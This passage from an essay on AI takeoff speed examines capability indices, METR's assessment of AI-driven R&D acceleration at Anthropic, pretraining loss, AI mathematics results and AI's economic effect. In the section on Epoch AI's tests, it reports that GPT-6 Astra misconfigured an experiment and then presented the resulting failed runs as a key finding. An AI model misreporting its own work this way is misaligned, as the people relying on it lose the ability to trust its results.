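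By early 2026 there were also too few tasks hard enough to test the best models. The longest took people about 30 hours, so nobody could measure a horizon much beyond that. By March METR had also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A smooth rise on checkable tasks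 could therefore hide a slow rise in judgment, and a later sudden improvement in judgment would be hard to see in the main trend.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd estimates that the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's own version of ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Subtracting the two months that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about four months.

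Anthropic also estimated how much its trend had steepened, and the answer depended on where the steeper line started:

| Start of the steeper line | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher figure comes almost entirely from two models released two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in June with the same score, the slope after Opus 4.6 would have been about half as steep. A slope calculated from so few points measures the jump between them and is weak evidence of the pace that will follow.

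Outside estimates on Epoch AI's public scale put Mythos Preview close to the industry-wide trend. Todd contrasted these with Anthropic's figures, but a commenter replied that the outsiders had only converted Anthropic's scores to that scale, so both results came from the same data. Both results can be right because Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so the model could be a jump for the company while only bringing it roughly level with the field.

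Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the company's earlier trend.

Later models suggest that a jump alone doesn't explain the rise in capabilities. METR studied Anthropic's public and internal models in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found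 that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.6 times as steep matches the points quite well. dprkay thinks METR's data rule out a jump alone but not this combination.

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's scores made the same twofold change in late 2025. The frontier did not accelerate fourfold, because each company sped up once and they took turns in the lead. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, its recent acceleration is a one-time change. If it sped up because AI was accelerating AI research, the pace should keep increasing.

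In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the highest ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record soon afterwards. Five points is about four months' progress at the earlier rate, before subtracting the time between releases. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. If GPT-5 was on trend, 14 points a year would have brought the record to about 168 by November 2026, so the actual record was five or six months ahead of the trend.

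These discontinuities are small when measured in years, but AI capabilities now improve a lot in a year. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, a 14-point gain corresponds to more than an eightfold increase in effective compute.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes closer to a continuous measure than any benchmark, because it has no threshold at which an answer becomes correct. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

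Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards and released OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from the company's own code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, calculated that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity went from falling roughly 2% a year to 14%. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

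At the new rate, the loss falls as far in nine months as it did in more than five years at the old rate. This departs from the trend much more than Mythos Preview did. But the loss fell over a series of models, so the change is mainly an acceleration.

The old rate was also unusually low. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped sharply by GPT-6.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw thinks the obvious explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. If so, this backlog was a small overhang, and part of the recent pace is catch-up that will end when OpenAI has used up the backlog.

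The shape of OpenAI's curve could partly be a measurement error. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be an artefact. METR finds that Anthropic's loss, in the curve Kaplan released, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. A bend in both companies' data is less likely to be an artefact, but Anthropic's smaller bend supports gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's.

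ECI has no matching break in early 2026. Conversely, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem, which loss doesn't capture. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis from an informal research note. If it is right, ECI may have risen fairly steadily because better use of reasoning drove progress while pretraining wasn't improving, and better pretraining drove it later. That steadiness would be partly luck, and progress on both at once could be faster than either trend suggests.

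Even a perfectly smooth loss curve wouldn't show when particular abilities will arrive. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would come at which level of loss.

### Mathematics

AI's output in mathematics has changed far more abruptly than the indices. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models hadn't made a single new discovery. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The conjecture,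 about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the following day.

Only a few months earlier, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had compared public records from before and after January 2026 and found some acceleration in mathematics, but nothing dramatic. The signal was weak in Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, for example. Mathematicians solved just under two of them a year between 2019 and 2025, and by August 2026 people and AI had solved two more and half of another. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, but that is more a measure of how much people wrote than of what they discovered.

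When scoring is all-or-nothing, a steady rise in ability is enough to produce a sudden increase in successful results. A proof is an extreme case. Suppose it takes 500 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time produces a complete proof in 0.7% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 61%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which few people would notice, makes complete proofs more than ninety times as common.

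Automatic checking, by contrast, should make the transition smoother in mathematics than in fields where nobody can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a computer can recognise a correct proof, the weaker model can make 100 independent attempts, with a 48% chance that at least one succeeds. Developers can therefore pay for more attempts to reach the threshold early, as AI Impacts expected the makers of its imaginary gun to do.

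The timing also reflects when companies disclosed their results. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on one day. The model that wrote them isn't public, so the public ECI scores can't show whether it was a jump in capability. OpenAI's staff may have seen a few months of rapid but continuous improvement.

Other fields moved at very different speeds. METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The OpenSSL project, which maintains an encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2026 by early August, compared with six in all of 2025, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly, so the real-world effect lagged behind the discoveries. METR suggests that people may simply have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than on AI for other kinds of research.

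The results for algorithms bear most directly on whether AI can speed up its own development. METR examined seven long-running efforts to make software more efficient, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and none showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish, the chess program, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. METR found this puzzling because researchers had already reported AI improving the best known results on several optimisation problems at little cost. It thought AI companies might plausibly be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret. OpenAI's loss record makes that more likely, because its models had been improving unusually fast since February while the public algorithms showed no matching speedup. But larger training runs would also have lowered the loss, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to separate their effect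 from that of better algorithms.

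## Studies of how much AI now speeds up AI developers' research

AI companies may be using AI to find better algorithms without publishing them, so the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up their research comes from inside the companies. Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research a good deal before it becomes transformative. If current systems already do this, the feedback loop of AI improving AI has begun with predecessor systems, as the gradual view predicts. If they hardly help, most of the acceleration is still to come, and more of it could come at once when AI can do research without people.

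### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. A METR team, with the combined hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

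METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, though factors of 1.3 and 3 were both plausible. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of ECI. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, and other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

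Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. He argues that these models also make it hard to explain the data by a single jump at Mythos Preview.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The pattern nostalgebraist noticed could also explain some of the difference. OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024, so a baseline that starts in March 2024 and includes OpenAI already contains much of that company's acceleration. If Anthropic was partly catching up, 1.4 is a better estimate for the field as a whole.

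METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Better training methods devised by people are one possible explanation besides AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for choosing 80%.

METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life", so most of the help must come from AI working alongside people. This fits the gradual view well, because predecessors are speeding up research before they can take it over. The time left could still be short, since doubling a rate of one order of magnitude a year would cut the time to cross Davidson's gap from four years to two. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building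 AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### How much the redactions matter

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

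Outsiders therefore can't check METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, or its judgment about bottlenecks. Even full access might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the twofold estimate as the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

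METR disclosed some possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't gone in expecting substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

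The biggest limitation is that METR measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, which may rise quickly while judgment improves slowly. METR considers the link between these scores and broader ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models get nearly everything right, so a few hard questions determine how much better a new model looks. One company's figures also can't show how much AI helps OpenAI or Google, which have different staff, chips and models.

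### Faster work, faster research and faster progress

When someone says that AI makes researchers ten times faster, they may mean that the researchers finish some tasks sooner, that their company makes more discoveries, or that its models improve more quickly. The size of the speedup can differ greatly between these measures.

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 0.05 weeks for the code and 0.5 weeks for everything else, or 0.55 weeks in total, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall.

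Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments are equally important and the company has no extra chips, research output is proportional to the square root of labour, so it rises by a factor of about 1.35, the square root of 1.8. Suppose also that better algorithms normally account for half of the growth in effective compute and bigger training runs for the other half. Only the algorithmic half speeds up, so making coding ten times faster raises the overall pace of progress to only 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35, or about 1.17 times what it was.

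*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because it's uncertain how much of the acceleration came from AI. Squaring those numbers gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

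Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when research is faster. Because the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Cotra compares a tenfold labour speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This would usually achieve more than employing ten times as many researchers, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order.

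The conclusion is very sensitive to the starting figure. The following table uses the simple model above, assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find:

| Overall progress compared with earlier pace | Progress with AI's contribution alone | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour speed-up needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
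| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

The figures that METR considers plausible therefore imply anything from about a twofold to an eighteenfold speed-up of labour. If algorithms account for 80% of progress instead of half, the labour speed-up needed for a twofold acceleration falls from 6.8-fold to fourfold. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that algorithms account for more than half of progress. A tenfold speed-up of labour is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from METR's result.

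If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, a shortage of chips looks less likely to severely hold back AI researchers, at least for now. In the earlier example where labour was a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5), unlimited labour could only double research effort. AI could hardly have made algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast under those conditions, unless it also helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

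### Self-reports and controlled trials

Before METR's assessment, much of the evidence came from asking people how much AI helped them. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this literally as a fourfold "serial labor acceleration", meaning that Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if its technical employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

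The engineers may have been answering an easier question, such as how much faster they finished the tasks they gave to AI. In its 2026 survey of people who use AI at work, METR asked separately about speed, meaning the change in how long tasks take, and value, meaning how much the work is worth to the worker, their team or their managers. Measuring speed can exaggerate the benefit because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to make twenty charts in an hour instead of two days, but need only one of them. Measuring speed can also miss some benefits, such as when AI makes more valuable projects possible.

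Controlled trials measure AI's effect on speed without relying on people's impressions. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

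The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so that slowdown doesn't show how AI affects developers now. But even after doing the work, the developers wrongly believed AI had sped them up, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask for a single speedup number. Someone who has used AI for every task for a year also has little idea how long the work would now take without it.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the sample was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably many of the most active AI users. People who rely on AI have little reason to join an experiment that may forbid it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, but thought that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound. The bias was limited because the selection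 affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but METR expected it to get worse as AI improved.

Surveys have probably overstated the benefit, while recent trials have understated it. Neither measures how much faster a company's models improve. In the simple model, even a true fourfold labour speed-up would only double research output and make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. That would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that the overall speed-up from Mythos Preview was "well short of" twofold.

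### Anthropic's measures of automation

Anthropic has published several figures on how much of its work AI does. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. The share was over 90% in September, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's October securities filing. Both figures count code by who typed it, and engineers still directed and reviewed much of it.

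The amount of code has grown even more. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as before. By the third quarter, the daily figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

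Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 note for METR that individual researchers who produce eight times as much code are plausibly more than twice as productive. In a simple version of the argument, research output combines code and other work. If code accounts for a third of the value and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa also considers a case in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and gets a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times.

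These results assume that the new code is as good as the old, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt it. AI may use twice as many lines to do the same job. Much of the extra code might be code that people would not have written without AI, and be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Some engineers may be producing code because it is fun. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks. The rise from eightfold to 45-fold is much larger than any measured improvement in Anthropic's models over the same months, even allowing for slightly different baselines, so line counts seem to be getting less informative.

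The share of research that AI leads is a more relevant measure. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Even if the estimate is right, that share would account for only part of a large speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast overall. For a labour speed-up of six or seven times, AI would also have to help a great deal with the research that people still lead.

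Other internal figures measure how well the models perform assigned tasks. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can easily score that task, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code for Anthropic's largest training runs, so the real savings would be much smaller. Tom's Hardware points out that all the June figures were unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

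### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Whether the pace of progress has doubled also has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that capabilities be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the acceleration plausibly come from AI doing that research.

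Anthropic assesses such risks in periodic reports, which METR reviews. The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied partly on other evidence that the model couldn't do such research. METR thought the report's staff survey was nearly useless for judging the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the wording was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

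METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The gradual view depends on the same distinction between speeding up research and fully automating it. A company that watches only for AI that can replace its researchers may miss the period in which AI makes them several times faster, and so may have less time than it expects before full automation.

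Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. The central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

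In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already met it.

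The choice of baseline matters more for takeoff speed than the small difference between 1.9 and 2.1. METR compares recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high, and one reason it gives is that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic improved its models faster at some earlier time without AI's help, it is further from the threshold than a doubling suggests.

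Companies could report more informative figures without giving away their methods. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of staff. For example, if a company's models improved faster while its researchers spent less time on experiments, that would be better evidence of automation than a count of lines of code. Governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish totals for the industry, which would help show whether Anthropic is typical.

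## The economic effect of AI so far

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the whole economy, not only AI research. His output test requires world output to double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. By late 2026, no such growth had begun. AI was already measurably affecting the US economy, but mostly through spending on data centres and a boom in AI companies' shares, and much less through the work AI did.

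### Spending on AI

American companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how different the US economy would be without the recent boom in this spending (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026).

By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three-quarters of the increase went on imports, which don't add to US output. The rest equals about 0.3% of GDP, and the model gives roughly the same figure for the whole effect of the buildout. The accompanying stock market boom also encouraged people to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6%, less than three months' growth at 3% a year. If data centre spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP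 every year, the buildout alone will have added about 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2028.

An earlier calculation by Furman suggested a much larger contribution. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that, by this calculation, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information processing. But simply subtracting the investment does not account for the imports that came with it, or for other growth that might have taken its place. Furman thought such growth might have made up about half of the difference.

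Spending on this scale shows what investors expect from AI, and only indirectly what AI does now. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple for big technology companies' $1 trillion investment to pay off.

### Productivity and adoption

If businesses were already getting a great deal out of AI, output per hour of work should be rising quickly. In the United States it has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total. Furman told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that AI may account for half a percentage point of that. In November he still called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

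Other economists see even less of an effect. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small effects so far and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for changes in working hours or in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that in 2026 the same equipment and workers were producing less than before.

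Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% of US firms at the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of businesses in a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives said they used it at about the same time. The surveys reached different firms, and a firm can answer yes even if only a few employees occasionally use a chatbot. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe adoption among US firms as widespread but shallow. The executives they surveyed thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains, and software developers in METR's 2025 trial similarly overestimated its effect.

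### How much paid work AI can do

Low productivity gains could mean that AI isn't yet good enough to do much paid work, or that businesses haven't caught up with what it can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these explanations by testing AI on 240 real freelance projects. The finished projects were mostly bought from freelancers, and all came with the original instructions and files. They cover 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

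An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional, and human evaluators compare their work. They count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

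The difference between those models shows that a small gain in capability can bring a large gain in usefulness. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the same ECI score, 169. Fable 5.2 scored only five points higher, equal to about four months' progress, yet completed roughly twice as many projects.

Someone has to check which of an AI's results are good enough, so completing 41% of projects doesn't necessarily mean replacing 41% of freelancers. Suppose a client tries AI first on every $200 project and hires a freelancer whenever the result is unacceptable. The client avoids an average of $5 in freelance fees per project if the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, and about $83 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time. If running the AI and checking its work costs $50 per project, trying AI first went from losing $45 per project to saving $33 in about a year. Clients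 would have had no reason to use the earlier system this way, however steadily it was improving.

The index also leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. Many jobs involve a lot of all three.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's tests are closer to an ordinary office job. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, from designing graphics to planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge a person's work.

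*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six recent models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have roughly the same ECI score. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

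*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why work that meets 65% of the criteria is still a failed task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employer using such work has to pay someone who knows enough to catch the mistake.

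If the October and November scores are comparable, the scores of Anthropic's Fable models rose from 65% to 82% within weeks without reaching the employee standard on any task. Such progress could have little economic effect until scores pass the standard, and if scores on many tasks are just below it, they could pass it at nearly the same time. But the result slightly understates how useful AI is, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI can already do. For example, Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try, and now partly automates that work.

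### Why the economy lags behind capability

Even a system that does a task well enough may take years to change how businesses work. American manufacturers began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the switch lasted into the 1940s (Rinehart 2026). AI should spread faster, since many businesses can use it on computers they already own, but they still have to give it access to their data, redesign jobs around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

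At first, these changes can cost more than they bring in. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI. Most don't yet use it on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it and have not yet seen any gains. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity falls before it rises.

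Regulation can keep a capable system out of use for longer still, and the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from those it can. Mihov gives the example of radiology, where AI can read X-rays and other scans, but hospitals want more radiologists than before because each one can now review many more images.

New models also arrive faster than businesses can adapt to them. Fable 5.1 was one of the two leaders in Epoch AI's October test, and Anthropic released its successor on 9 November. A business that takes a year to redesign a process around one model will see several better ones before it finishes. It can usually switch to a newer model without starting again, but some businesses may prefer to wait. Developers may also move their chips and staff to the next model before customers have found most of the current one's uses. Furman says that people use only a fraction of what existing models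 can do, so productivity would keep rising even if AI stopped improving.

### How a short timeline affects the output test

These delays matter more if transformative AI is close. Kokotajlo expects world output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. For takeoff to be gradual by Christiano's definition, weaker AI would have to be widely used for long enough to double output before then. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is only a few years away, which leaves too little time for that, so he expects takeoff to be sudden by this definition.

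Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the test becomes. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2026. The table gives the growth needed after that for output to double over the four years before the first one-year doubling begins:

| Start of the first one-year doubling | Years left after 2026 | Growth needed in each of those years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2028 | 1 | 83% |
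| January 2029 | 2 | 37% |
| January 2030 | 3 | 25% |
| January 2031 | 4 | 19% |

If the one-year doubling of output begins in 2028, takeoff counts as gradual only if output grows by 83% in 2027, which is almost a one-year doubling. Even if each AI system until then were only slightly better than the last, takeoff would still almost certainly count as sudden.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, makes a similar argument based on the speed of AI development. Developers are scaling up AI much faster than it produces economic value, and Habryka expects the gap to grow as AI automates AI research. He offered to bet at two to one against Christiano's central predictions, and would be surprised, though not very, if the world economy doubled at all before growth became much faster. He also found the smoothness of AI progress so far mildly surprising, but doesn't count it heavily against a sudden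 takeoff. He thinks people who expect a sudden takeoff always expected it to start when AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself.

Kokotajlo's argument requires something that holds back predecessor systems but not superintelligence. If superintelligence also has to wait for permits, factories and power stations, the first one-year doubling of output comes later, which leaves more time for a four-year doubling to finish first. There is some reason to expect superintelligence to be held back less. An AI that can do a whole job doesn't need people to check its work, so a business could hand the job over without redesigning it around human supervisors. It might also find ways around legal obstacles. But it would still have to build factories and power stations, and nobody knows how quickly it could do that.

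### What the output figures could miss

AI may already have benefits that GDP doesn't measure. RAND, a research organisation, points out that GDP largely excludes free services such as chatbots, and that statisticians find it hard to account for rapid improvements in quality. But these unmeasured benefits are probably nowhere near transformative. If a billion people each got $500 a year of unmeasured value from AI, the total would be $500 billion, or 0.5% of world output.

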